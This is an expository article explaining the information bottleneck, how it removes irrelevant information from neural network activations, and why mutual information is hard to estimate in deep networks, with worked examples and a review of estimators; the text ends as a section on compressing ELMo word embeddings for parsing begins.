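# The information bottleneck as a way to remove irrelevant information from neural network internals

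## The information bottleneck, sufficiency and minimality

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about a second. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed it as a general definition of "relevant" information. Early uses included clustering English words and studying how neurons encode stimuli. Researchers later applied it to artificial neural networks, some to reduce a network's internal activations to the part that matters for an output, and others to study whether networks discard irrelevant information on their own during training.

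The first purpose matters because an activation vector, the list of numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next, usually carries far more information about the input than the output requires. Language models are an extreme case. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots, which predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. It proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activation vectors at the last token, at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. Exceptions exist, for instance when two tokens have exactly the same embedding, but someone would have to engineer them. The paper also reports billions of comparisons across six models, which found no two prompts with the same vector.

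So the vector from which a model predicts a single next token also identifies every word of the prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up, describes recovering the prompt as a problem with one correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently. Someone who wants to explain one prediction wants to keep only the information in the vector that is relevant to that prediction, and so needs a way to measure relevance.

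### Information in bits

The entropy H(A) of a variable A is the average number of bits, or well-chosen yes-or-no questions, needed to learn its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, because its result is easier to guess. The mutual information I(A;B) is the average number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. It equals H(B) − H(B|A), where H(B|A) is the average entropy left in B after learning A. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A;B) = I(B;A), and it is zero exactly when A and B are independent.

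The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes. It is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes from p with a code designed for q, so it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The mutual information between the input and T is the average, over inputs x, of the KL divergence from p(t|x), the distribution of T given x, to p(t), the distribution of T over all inputs.

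Throughout, X is the input, T is the internal representation and Y is the target. T depends only on X, possibly with some added randomness. The data processing inequality then guarantees that I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), so T cannot contain more information about Y than X does.

For example, let X consist of two fair, independent bits, a shape (circle or square) and a colour (red or blue). Let Y be the shape, except that a random error flips it one time in ten. The entropy of Y is 1 bit. Once X is known, only the error is uncertain, which leaves 0.469 bits. Therefore I(X;Y) = 0.531 bits, all of it from the shape.

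### Sufficient and minimal representations

A representation T is *sufficient* for Y when it keeps all the information X contains about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). A copy of the input, T = X, is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not require compression. A *minimal* representation has the smallest I(X;T) among the sufficient ones.

Both terms come from classical statistics, where a sufficient statistic is a deterministic function of the data, and a minimal one is a function of every other sufficient statistic. A minimal sufficient statistic is therefore the coarsest summary that loses nothing about Y. To construct it, one groups all inputs x that give the same distribution p(y|x) and lets T name the group. In the example, red and blue squares give the same odds for Y, and so do red and blue circles, so there are two groups and T = shape.

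To see how much of a representation is surplus, split the information that T carries about X and Y jointly. The chain rule for mutual information allows two ways of doing so:

I(T;X,Y) = I(X;T) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

Because T depends on X alone, it has nothing to add about Y for someone who already knows X, and I(T;Y|X) = 0. This leaves

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y).

The first term on the right is the relevant information. The second, I(X;T|Y), is the *irrelevant information*, which is what T still tells us about X once Y is known. The table gives these quantities, in bits, for four candidates. One is a noisy copy of the shape, flipped with probability 0.1 independently of the error in Y. The last column is for the objective introduced below.

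| T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | I(X;T\|Y) | I(X;T) − 1.7 I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of X | 2.000 | 0.531 | 1.469 | 1.097 |
| Shape | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.097 |
| Shape, flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 | −0.013 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

T = shape still contains 0.469 irrelevant bits, even though it discards colour. These bits describe the label error. Someone who knows Y and then learns the shape finds out whether a flip occurred, which is information about X that Y did not contain. Every sufficient T must keep these bits. "Irrelevant" in this technical sense is therefore slightly broader than "unrelated to the target", and a minimal representation may contain a lot of irrelevant information when labels are noisy.

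### The 1999 objective

A representation is either sufficient or not, but in practice one often wants to give up a little relevant information to save a lot of storage. Tishby and colleagues approached this tradeoff through rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression. In that theory, one chooses a distortion function, which measures how bad it is to replace a signal x with a codeword t. The theory then gives the smallest rate, I(X;T), that keeps the average distortion under a chosen limit.

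The trouble, as they saw it, lies in the first step. Whoever chooses the distortion function has already decided which features of the signal count, and for something like speech nobody knows the right choice. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, by orders of magnitude, and still keeps every word. Their remedy was to name a second variable, Y, and let the joint statistics of X and Y settle what counts as distortion. One then looks for the random mapping p(t|x) that minimises

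I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The first term penalizes each bit that T keeps about the input, and the second rewards each bit it keeps about the target, with weight β. At β = 0 all inputs collapse to one point, and T retains more detail as β grows. Some later papers put β on the compression term instead, which reverses its effect. Substituting the identity above turns the objective into I(X;T|Y) − (β − 1) I(T;Y), so one can equally read it as penalizing only irrelevant information.

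Tishby and colleagues showed that the best mapping satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t) · exp(−β · KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x, β),

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. An input goes mostly to codewords that make similar predictions about Y. Nobody put the KL divergence into the problem. It comes out of the minimisation and plays the part of the distortion function, and its average equals I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), the relevant information that T has lost. Since p(y|t) depends in turn on p(t|x), the equation defines its solution only implicitly. Their algorithm cycles through updates of p(t|x), p(t) and p(y|t) until they settle, though different starting points may lead to different solutions.

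*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) connects the objective to a communication task. An encoder sees only X, a noisy observation of Y, and sends a message from which a receiver assigns probabilities to the values of Y. When the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the receiver gave to the true value, the lowest possible message rate equals the smallest I(X;T) for a required I(T;Y). Setting that requirement to its maximum, I(X;Y), gives the minimal sufficient representation. A lower requirement gives an approximate version of it, and the mapping may be random, which the classical definition does not allow.

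The two-bit example shows that the randomness matters. At β = 1.7 the noisy copy of the shape has the lowest score in the table, below both the exact shape and the constant. Compared with the exact shape, the noise removes 0.469 bits from I(X;T), which lowers the score by 0.469, and loses 0.211 bits about Y, which raises it by only 0.359. A flip probability of about 0.16 works better than 0.1 and brings the score down to −0.018. The formula for p(t|x) confirms this value. With a flip probability of 0.16, the usual label for a codeword's own shape has probability 0.772 given that codeword. The KL divergence from the true probability of 0.9 is 0.080 bits for the matching codeword and 1.488 bits for the other. At β = 1.7 these produce weights in the ratio 5.25 to 1, or 0.84 to 0.16.

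As β grows, the exact shape overtakes the 10% copy at about β = 2.2, and by β = 5 the best flip probability has dropped to roughly 0.00015. Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, showed that for any pair X and Y there is a threshold for β below which a constant T is optimal. The threshold is one divided by the largest achievable ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T). In the example this ratio is 0.531 for the exact shape and 0.602 for the 10% copy, and it climbs towards 0.64 as the copy gets noisier, but never passes it. That ceiling is (1 − 2 × 0.1)², an instance of the strong data processing inequalities that *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) treats in general. The objective is therefore at least (1 − 0.64β) I(X;T) for any T. For β below 1/0.64 = 1.5625, this bound is positive unless T holds no information about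 X, so a constant T is optimal.

Wu and colleagues found the same sharp threshold in a trained network. They took images of handwritten zeros and ones, flipped 20% of the labels, and trained bottleneck models at many values of β. Below β = 3.25, the models did no better than guessing. The two-bit formula would put the threshold at 1/0.36, or about 2.8, for digits that a model could tell apart perfectly. The observed threshold was higher, and they point out that a limited model adds its own uncertainty about Y. With heavier label noise, the threshold could reach about 500. An empty T is therefore weak evidence that the activation held no information about the target, because β may have been too small.

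### Why compression removes nuisances

Nothing in the objective mentions colour, yet in the example colour is the first thing to go. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, gave a general reason. They define a nuisance as a variable N that affects the input but is independent of the target, so that I(N;Y) = 0. Lighting in a photograph is a typical case when the target is the object. Their result, in the notation used here, is

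I(T;N) ≤ I(X;T) − I(T;Y).

The proof takes three steps. T depends on Y and N only through X, so the data processing inequality gives I(T;Y,N) ≤ I(X;T). The chain rule splits the left side into I(T;N) + I(T;Y|N). And because N and Y are independent, knowing N beforehand cannot make T less informative about Y:

I(T;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|T,N) ≥ H(Y) − H(Y|T) = I(T;Y).

Combining these steps and rearranging gives the bound. Its right-hand side is the irrelevant information I(X;T|Y), so reducing that quantity lowers the limit on how much information T can contain about any nuisance, including those nobody has listed.

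Colour is a nuisance in the example. When T is all of X, it holds 1 bit about colour, and the bound is 1.469 bits. When T is the shape, it holds no information about colour, and the bound is 0.469 bits. The gap is 0.469 bits in both cases, which is H(Y|X), the entropy of the labelling error. This fits Achille and Soatto's proof that, for a sufficient representation, some nuisance always comes within H(Y|X) of the bound, so the gap is zero when the input fully determines the label. They conclude from this that a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal.

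They also illustrated the effect on photographs of faces. They trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes, then trained a second network to rebuild each photograph from the classifier's internal representation. As they tightened a limit on the information in the classifier's weights, the backgrounds and hairstyles in the rebuilt photographs became increasingly random, while the facial features stayed. This shows the removal of nuisances that nobody had specified in advance, but only indirectly, because the limit applied to the weights and not directly to I(X;T).

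Achille and Soatto discuss a problem with defining a nuisance as a variable N that adds no information about Y once X is known. If X determines Y, every variable fits this definition, which makes it useless. The case where X determines Y causes worse problems for the bottleneck itself.

### When the input determines the target

Suppose the random error in the example never occurs, so that Y is the shape. Then T = Y keeps 1 bit about X, all of it relevant, and is both sufficient and minimal. But it is worthless as an explanation of what inside a network led it to label a picture "square", because we would learn only that the network held the information "square".

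Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed how far the problem goes. Let Y = f(X) for any function f. Since I(X;T) is never smaller than I(T;Y), and I(T;Y) never exceeds H(Y), every T satisfies, for β above 1,

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y).

T = Y reaches this floor. It is therefore optimal at every β above 1, and turning the dial does not produce the gradual series of coarser summaries that one might hope for. (Kolchinsky and colleagues put β on the compression term, where the same range runs from 0 to 1.)

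Fixing I(X;T) directly still gives access to the intermediate trade-offs, but some of the solutions there are no more helpful. One example is setting T equal to Y with some probability and to a fixed blank symbol otherwise. Every such mixture is optimal for the amount of information it keeps, but it compresses by discarding Y some of the time, without grouping the inputs in any way that a person would find informative. The authors do not rule out better solutions. A T that grouped dog breeds together and kept teapots separate might match the mixture on both I(X;T) and I(T;Y), but the objective would not favor it over the mixture.

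Deterministic targets are common because most classification datasets give each input one label. Even where people would disagree about the label, the input usually occurs only once in the training data, with one label. A tiny amount of label noise doesn't help much, since Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that both difficulties, the solution's insensitivity to β and the uninformative mixtures, persist approximately when Y is nearly a function of X.

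Their experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, supports this. The representation was a hidden layer of two units with added Gaussian noise, which kept I(X;T) finite (in a noise-free network with continuous inputs it can be infinite). Varying β produced three kinds of solution: no compression, ten tight clusters, one per digit, and total collapse. Squaring I(X;T) in the objective recovered the points in between, but the groupings there were arbitrary. One run put the digits 1 and 7 in clusters of their own and the other eight digits together, while other runs with the same settings grouped them differently.

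Minimal sufficient representations also have this difficulty when the targets are noisy. They group inputs by p(y|x), so they are always equivalent to the predicted distribution over Y. For a language model whose Y is a token sampled from its output, this distribution is the list of next-token probabilities, which the researcher could have read off the last layer without a bottleneck.

The method still works because nobody searches over all possible T. In the MNIST experiment, the mixtures never appeared because a layer with added Gaussian noise cannot produce them, and this form of T favoured clusters instead. Someone explaining a network can restrict T deliberately by placing the bottleneck at an early layer, before the network has computed its answer, and allowing T to be only the original activation with noise mixed into some of its parts. T then usually cannot equal Y, and the solution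 shows which parts of that layer had to stay intact. The explanation depends largely on these two choices. Using a different layer, or applying noise to whole image regions instead of single units, can give a different explanation of the same prediction, and the objective alone gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### Relevant to what

The remaining decision is the choice of Y, which Tishby and colleagues stressed determines what counts as relevant. For a speech recording, Y might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and the two require quite different summaries of the same sound wave. Three relevance targets are common in work on neural networks.

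The *true label* is the natural target when one trains a network, because the network ought to predict it. The *model's own output* is the target for explaining what the network does, right or wrong. Kolchinsky and colleagues write Y for the true label and Ŷ for the prediction, and their proofs concern Y. A *property the researcher chose*, such as a word's part of speech, is the target for finding out whether a representation contains that property.

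Different choices of Y can make the bottleneck keep different information. For example, a layer might hold both shape and colour in a badly trained network that should output the shape but copies the colour instead. If Y is the true label, a good bottleneck keeps the shape and deletes the colour, even though the network uses only the colour. It keeps the colour and deletes the shape if Y is the model's output. A researcher who chooses shape as the property of interest will find a full bit of information about it in the layer, and may wrongly conclude that shape affects the output.

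Choosing the model's output as the target is the right start for an explanation, but mutual information measures only statistical association. Suppose every square in the researcher's data is red and every circle is blue. Then T = shape predicts the colour-copying network's output perfectly, and I(T;Ŷ) is the same whether T keeps shape or colour. To find out which one the network uses, the researcher has to replace the original activation with the compressed T, run the remaining layers, and include inputs that break the correlation, such as a blue square.

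## Why mutual information is hard to estimate in deep networks

The two-bit example was easy to work out because X had only four possible values, with known probabilities. In a real network, the activations are vectors of hundreds or thousands of real numbers, and researchers know their distribution only from a finite set of inputs. This creates a conceptual problem and a statistical one. The conceptual problem is that in an ordinary network I(X;T) is often infinite, or the same at every layer, so even a perfect estimate would be uninformative. The statistical problem is that even a finite and meaningful I(X;T) may be far too large to establish from any realistic number of samples.

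### Infinite and constant information

Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. To see what this does to I(X;T), let X be a single number with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and let T be X plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For two jointly Gaussian numbers with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). Here that equals

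I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²).

At a noise level of 0.1 this gives 3.33 bits, and at 0.01 it gives 6.64. Each further tenfold cut in the noise adds about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), or one more decimal digit of X. The total grows without limit as the noise vanishes, and I(X;T) is infinite for a noise-free copy because it contains every digit of X.

The same happens in a deterministic layer with continuous inputs, even one that discards a great deal. A ReLU unit, for instance, outputs zero for every negative value of X, so it loses all distinctions among those values. But it passes positive values through unchanged, and that alone makes I(X;T) infinite. We therefore cannot say that one layer holds less information than another, because both amounts are infinite.

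Researchers often avoid the infinity by treating their dataset as the whole distribution, so that X has only as many values as there are examples. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that this does not help much, because in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, different inputs almost always produce different activations, even if the difference is tiny. I(X;T) then equals H(X) whatever the weights are. For 1,000 equally likely images, it is 9.97 bits at every layer, before and after training. I(T;Y) also equals I(X;Y), so every layer counts as sufficient. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at a language model's last token, so that vector contains H(X) bits about the prompt whether the network is random or trained.

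The underlying reason is that mutual information does not change under an invertible transformation. If we can compute T′ from T and T from T′, both hold the same information about X. I(X;T) depends on which inputs T distinguishes, not on how far apart their activations lie or how much computation it would take to separate them. A stack of random invertible layers could scramble a photograph beyond recognition without changing I(X;T). The scrambled version seems less informative because a decoder of limited power could extract less from it, but what such a decoder can extract is usable information, which is a different quantity from mutual information.

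### Bins, noise and random weights

There are several ways to get a finite number that varies from layer to layer. Each of them changes what one is measuring.

The most common estimation method is to quantise, which means dividing the range of each unit into bins of fixed width and recording only the bin. T is then discrete, and because X determines the bin, I(X;T) is the entropy of the bins. For a single unit with T = X, where X is standard normal, a bin width of 0.1 gives 5.37 bits. If the unit instead outputs 10X and the bins stay the same, the estimate rises to 8.69 bits, even though the next layer could undo the change by dividing its weights by ten. A network whose weights grew during training would therefore appear to learn more about its inputs for this reason alone.

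Binning can also show compression where there is none. Suppose training gathers the activations for those 1,000 images into two tight clusters of 500, and each cluster fits inside its own bin. The estimate falls to 1 bit, but the true value stays at 9.97 bits as long as no two images have identical activations. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe experiments in which the binned estimate tracked this kind of clustering. Geiger (2020), who reviewed studies that plot I(X;T) against I(T;Y) during training, likewise concluded that the compression in those plots is probably geometric, which matters for the dispute over whether networks have a compression phase.

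Binning measures how spread out the activations are at a scale the researcher chose, so it is misleading to call the result the information T holds about X. For narrow bins, the estimate is close to the differential entropy of T (the version of entropy for continuous variables) minus the logarithm of the bin width. An invertible map changes differential entropy by the average logarithm of how much it stretches the space around each point, so differential entropy falls when a layer squeezes activations together. This is still worth measuring, because activations that lie close together are harder for later layers to separate if there is any imprecision.

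Setting the bin size to the precision of the computer's own arithmetic makes I(X;T) finite and may seem less arbitrary, but nearly every input still gets its own value, so the result is again roughly the constant H(X). With continuous inputs, the total keeps growing as the arithmetic becomes more precise, because the last digit of an activation counts as much as the first.

Adding noise has a similar problem with scale, and the result depends on where the noise is added. Suppose one layer outputs X and the next multiplies it by ten. If a researcher adds noise of 0.1 to each layer's output only for the measurement, the mutual information with the input is 3.33 bits for the first layer and 6.64 bits for the second. The second layer appears to contain more information about the input than the first, even though the first is its only source, which would violate the data processing inequality.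 The contradiction disappears if the noise is part of the network's computation, so that the second layer multiplies the noisy output of the first and then adds noise of its own. The two values are then 3.33 and 3.32 bits.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy favour adding Gaussian noise to the output of every neuron. They report that such networks generalise about as well as deterministic ones, sometimes better, and learn similar representations. However, the noisy network is a different network. Someone who wants to explain an existing model can add noise at one layer and run the remaining layers as they are, but I(X;T) then describes the noisy activation, while the original activation still contains everything it did before.

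One can also put the randomness in the weights. If the weights vary around their trained values, T varies for a fixed X and I(X;T) becomes finite. The noise scale can then depend partly on the network, since one can give each weight as much noise as possible without raising the loss above a chosen limit. Only information that is robust to this noise counts towards the total. But one still has to choose the limit, and the result describes a family of networks. If we measure how much information passes through one particular circuit and average over a broad family, such as all weight settings that fit the training data well, the average will include many networks that compute the same output without that circuit. A narrower family stays closer to the trained network, but as it shrinks to a single network, I(X;T) grows towards infinity again.

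None of this is necessary when the variables are already random. For example, when a language model samples its tokens, the mutual information between the third and eighth tokens of its completions to a given prompt is finite. The difficulty is specific to measuring how much information a deterministic activation contains about the input that produced it, which is what the bottleneck's compression term measures.

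### How many bits a sample can establish

Once we have chosen a form of noise for which I(X;T) is finite, we still have to estimate it from data. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, counts how often each value and each pair of values occurs among N samples and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. Frequencies from N samples have an entropy of at most log₂ N bits, so the estimate can't exceed that, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 samples.

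When values rarely repeat, the plug-in estimate also reaches its maximum, whatever the true value is. Mutual information is the sum of the two variables' entropies minus their joint entropy. If two independent variables have so many possible values that all 1,000 samples of each are different, the two empirical entropies and the empirical joint entropy are all 9.97 bits. The estimate is then 9.97 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

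Coarser bins make values repeat more often, but the total number of bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten bins per dimension, five dimensions for X and five for T produce ten billion bins to fill. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) puts the practical limit of traditional methods at around ten dimensions in total. Methods that use distances between neighbouring points instead of bins also need exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows.

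Even with a better estimator, a lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution can grow only logarithmically with the number of samples. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) considered any procedure that computes such a bound from N samples with 99% confidence. They proved that if N is at least 50, the bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) with a probability of at least 96%, whatever the data. With that probability, a thousand samples give a lower bound of at most about 27 bits, and a million give at most about 47.

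The proof rests on the same arithmetic as the birthday paradox. Imagine 1,000 draws from a variable, all different. A variable with infinitely many values would produce this, but so would one with 100 million equally likely values, about 99.5% of the time. The latter has an entropy of only 26.6 bits. The draws do not reveal which of the two we have, so a procedure that is right for every distribution must allow for the smaller entropy. Mutual information between discrete variables is never larger than the entropy of either, and the same restriction therefore applies to it. (Continuous variables reduce to this case, because their mutual information is the largest value one can obtain by binning them.)

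Suppose each token of a 100-token prompt adds 3 bits that the earlier tokens did not determine. The last-token vector then holds 300 bits about the prompt. Guaranteeing from samples alone that it holds this much information would take about 10⁴⁴ samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes, from a related theorem, that the required number of samples grows exponentially with the mutual information.

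The theorem covers only lower bounds that are guaranteed for every distribution, so a researcher who knows or assumes something about the distribution may do better. Upper bounds also fall outside the theorem, and McAllester and Stratos point out that a feasible number of samples is enough to estimate one for a large entropy. One can train a model to predict the variable, and its average loss, the cross-entropy, can fall below the true entropy only through sampling error. They propose estimating mutual information as the difference between two entropies estimated this way. Because both are upper bounds, their difference can be too high or too low and is not a guaranteed bound, but in their experiments on synthetic data this estimator did better than the lower bounds then in use.

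The limit also matters much less for I(T;Y) than for I(X;T). I(T;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), which is 3.3 bits for ten equally common classes and at most 15.6 bits for a next token from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are usually enough samples to estimate amounts of this size. I(X;T), which measures how much a bottleneck has removed, has no such cap.

### The two variational bounds

Bottleneck methods for deep networks mostly train on an upper bound on I(X;T) and a lower bound on I(T;Y) instead of estimating either term directly. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version that most later work follows. Before it, exact solutions were practical mainly when the variables were all discrete or all jointly Gaussian.

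The compression term, I(X;T), is the average KL divergence from p(t|x) to p(t). We usually know p(t|x), because we designed the encoder. It might be a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of T, with T drawn from the corresponding Gaussian. What we lack is p(t), which would require averaging the encoder over every possible input. So we put in its place a fixed distribution r(t), often called the prior, such as a standard normal. Splitting the logarithm of p(t|x)/r(t) into the logarithms of p(t|x)/p(t) and p(t)/r(t) and taking averages gives

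average of KL[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)] = I(X;T) + KL[p(t) ‖ r(t)].

The left side exceeds I(X;T) by exactly KL[p(t) ‖ r(t)]. A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound. For Gaussians, this bound has a simple formula in which each coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ contributes ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats.

For the prediction term, I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T), and the difficulty is p(y|t), the true distribution of the target given the representation. We train a decoder q(y|t) to approximate it. The average of −log q(y|t) over the data is the decoder's usual cross-entropy loss, and

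average of −log q(y|t) = H(Y|T) + average of KL[p(y|t) ‖ q(y|t)].

Again the last term cannot be negative. The decoder's loss is therefore at least H(Y|T), which means that

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(y|t).

Since nothing in the network affects H(Y), we can drop it. Combining the two bounds gives a quantity that, apart from this constant, is never below the objective I(X;T) − β I(T;Y):

average of KL[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)] − β · average of log q(y|t).

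*Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) writes the loss in this form. Alemi and colleagues put β on the KL term instead. To train the encoder by gradient descent, they compute T as the mean plus the standard deviation times a random number. The random number does not depend on the weights, so gradients pass through the sampling step.

A loose upper bound on mutual information can make a claim in bits badly wrong. In the earlier example of a single Gaussian number with noise of 0.1, I(X;T) is 3.33 bits. With a standard normal prior, the upper bound is almost exact because T is nearly standard normal. Multiplying T by ten, noise included, is invertible, so T still holds 3.33 bits, but the bound rises to 72.1 bits. The extra 68.8 bits measure only the mismatch between T and the prior. A network trained with this bound as a penalty will learn to avoid such a scale, but the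 bound may be far too high for activations that were not trained to fit the prior.

The compression bound is an upper bound, so a value of 2 bits shows that T holds at most 2 bits about the input, but a value of 72 bits is consistent with T holding anything from almost none to 72. A layer with a bound of 50 bits may therefore hold more information than a layer with a bound of 70. The prediction bound is a lower bound, so a low value may mean that T lacks information about Y or that the decoder is too weak to extract it. Subtracting the prediction bound from the compression bound gives an upper bound on the irrelevant information, I(X;T|Y). Errors in both bounds raise this estimate, so a bottleneck will tend to look as if it keeps more irrelevant information than it does.

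In Alemi and colleagues' MNIST experiments with a 256-dimensional bottleneck, the most accurate settings gave an upper bound on I(X;T) of roughly 10 to 100 bits. Identifying one of the ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. Some of the surplus must be irrelevant information that the bottleneck kept, and some may be the gap between the bound and the true mutual information, but the results do not show how much comes from each.

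### Neural estimators

The upper bound requires a known p(t|x). Researchers who have only pairs of samples usually train a second network, called a critic, to tell true pairs from shuffled ones. A true pair is an input with its own activation, and a shuffled pair is an input with another input's activation. If T holds no information about X, the two kinds are statistically identical. The better a critic can distinguish them, the higher the mutual information must be.

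A formula of Donsker and Varadhan turns this idea into a number. For any function f(x,t) that scores pairs,

I(X;T) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs),

in nats, and the best possible f makes the two sides equal. MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, replaces both averages with sample averages and trains f to make the result as large as possible.

Because of the exponential, a handful of shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate the second average. Suppose the critic gives every true pair in a sample of 1,000 a score of 20, and every shuffled pair a score of 0. The estimate is then 20 nats, or 29 bits. But if one shuffled pair in a thousand would score 20, it is quite likely that none would appear among 1,000 samples. Such pairs would contribute about e²⁰/1000 to the average, and including them would reduce the estimate to ln 1000, which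 is 6.9 nats or 10 bits. McAllester and Stratos use this argument to show why the method cannot guarantee more than ln N nats from N samples. They also found a mistake in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. The correct number grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

In practice this makes MINE's estimates vary a lot from run to run. Two popular alternatives reduce the variance but add bias. For each input in a batch of N pairs, InfoNCE divides the exponentiated score of the input with its own activation by the average exponentiated score of that input with all N activations. The average includes the true pair, so the ratio can't exceed N and the estimate can't exceed log₂ N, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. SMILE keeps MINE's formula but clips the scores in the second average to a fixed range, so that no single pair can dominate. Its estimate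 has no fixed upper limit, but clipping removes the guarantee that the estimate lies below the true value.

Abdelaleem and colleagues tested these estimators on artificial data with known mutual information. They drew two sets of ten Gaussian variables, correlated in pairs, and passed each set through its own fixed random network to produce a 500-dimensional vector. When the true value was 4 bits, InfoNCE and SMILE both came close once they had a few hundred samples. When it was 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 because of its ceiling, and SMILE greatly overestimated it when there was enough data to train for longer. Both failures would be hard to spot in a real experiment, where the true value is unknown.

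### A protocol for high-dimensional data

Their 2025 protocol is meant to make such failures visible, starting with overfitting. As the critic trains on a finite dataset, its estimate on the training data keeps rising past the true value with no obvious sign of error, while its estimate on held-out data rises and then collapses. They report the training estimate from the point where the held-out estimate peaks, arguing that the held-out estimate tends to be too low. This goes against normal practice in machine learning, and their argument assumes that the critic is already close to the best possible one.

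The researcher then repeats the procedure on smaller portions of the data, first halves, then thirds, and so on down to tenths. If the estimates lie roughly on a straight line as the portions shrink, the researcher extends the line in the other direction to predict the result for an infinite dataset, with an error range. If they curve, the researcher reports that no reliable estimate is possible. To guard against a critic that is too simple, the researcher also increases the number of dimensions in which it compares X and T until the estimate stops rising.

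To estimate higher values of mutual information, Abdelaleem and colleagues add a bottleneck to the estimator. The critic compresses each variable into a noisy code, and training applies the same KL penalty toward a standard normal prior that Alemi and colleagues use. With this change, SMILE accurately estimated the true value of 8 bits instead of overshooting it.

The results are impressive for the chosen data. On the 500-dimensional data with 4 bits of mutual information, the protocol recovered nearly the exact value from 256 samples. Another test used pairs of 784-dimensional MNIST images that shared only a digit label, one image rotated and rescaled and the other covered in noise, so the true value was 3.3 bits. From 16,384 pairs, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits. On a standard set of 40 test problems, it matched or beat plain InfoNCE. On one problem, with 50 Gaussian dimensions on each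 side and a true value of 1.62 nats, InfoNCE gave 1.40 and the protocol gave 1.60 ± 0.03.

Estimation was harder for pairs of small colour photographs that shared one of 10 or one of 100 object classes. When the critic learned from scratch, its estimates were still rising at around 100,000 samples. With a frozen, already trained image network in front of the critic, the estimates settled quickly, at about 3 bits for 10 classes and 4 bits for 100. Perfectly distinct classes would give 3.3 and 6.6 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute the shortfall for 100 classes to similarities between classes. This is plausible, but the frozen network may also have discarded some of the information the photographs shared. The two explanations cannot be distinguished in this experiment because the true value is unknown.

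All these successes rely on the assumption that the two variables depend on each other through a small number of underlying dimensions. The artificial data had ten. When Abdelaleem and colleagues raised the number to 100 and kept the total at 4 bits, even 100,000 samples recovered only part of the information, and with 500 the estimate stayed far too low. Their theoretical analysis, which covers only Gaussian data, suggests that the number of samples needed just to detect a dependence grows with the square of the number of underlying dimensions. The checks help because a curved line is a sign of failure, but Abdelaleem and colleagues concede that a critic that is too limited or badly trained can produce a straight line and a wrong answer.

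This makes the protocol much better suited to I(T;Y) than to I(X;T). A label with a few classes shares only a few bits with an activation, and those bits may well lie in a few dimensions. The input shares nearly everything the layer represents with the activation it produces, often across hundreds of dimensions, but the protocol was tested only up to about 10 bits. For the compression term, I(X;T), the upper bound with a known source of noise is usually more practical, provided one reads it as a maximum.

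## Compressing word embeddings to what a parser needs

Variational bounds let a researcher compress a trained network's activations while keeping information about a chosen target, without retraining the network. *Specializing Word Embeddings (for Parsing) by Information Bottleneck* (Li and Eisner, 2019) used this method to find out what a language model's word vectors contain about grammar. The paper won a best paper award at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, and is still the clearest example of the approach.

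Li and Eisner ran all their experiments on ELMo, a language model that predates today's chatbots, though they also discuss the slightly later BERT. ELMo turns each word of a sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Its bottom layer, layer 0, depends only on the word's spelling, so "run" has the same vector in every sentence. Layers 1 and 2 combine this with information from the rest of the sentence.

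### The set-up

The target Y is the sentence's dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "She reads old books", "books" depends on "reads" as its object, and "old" depends on "books" as a modifier.

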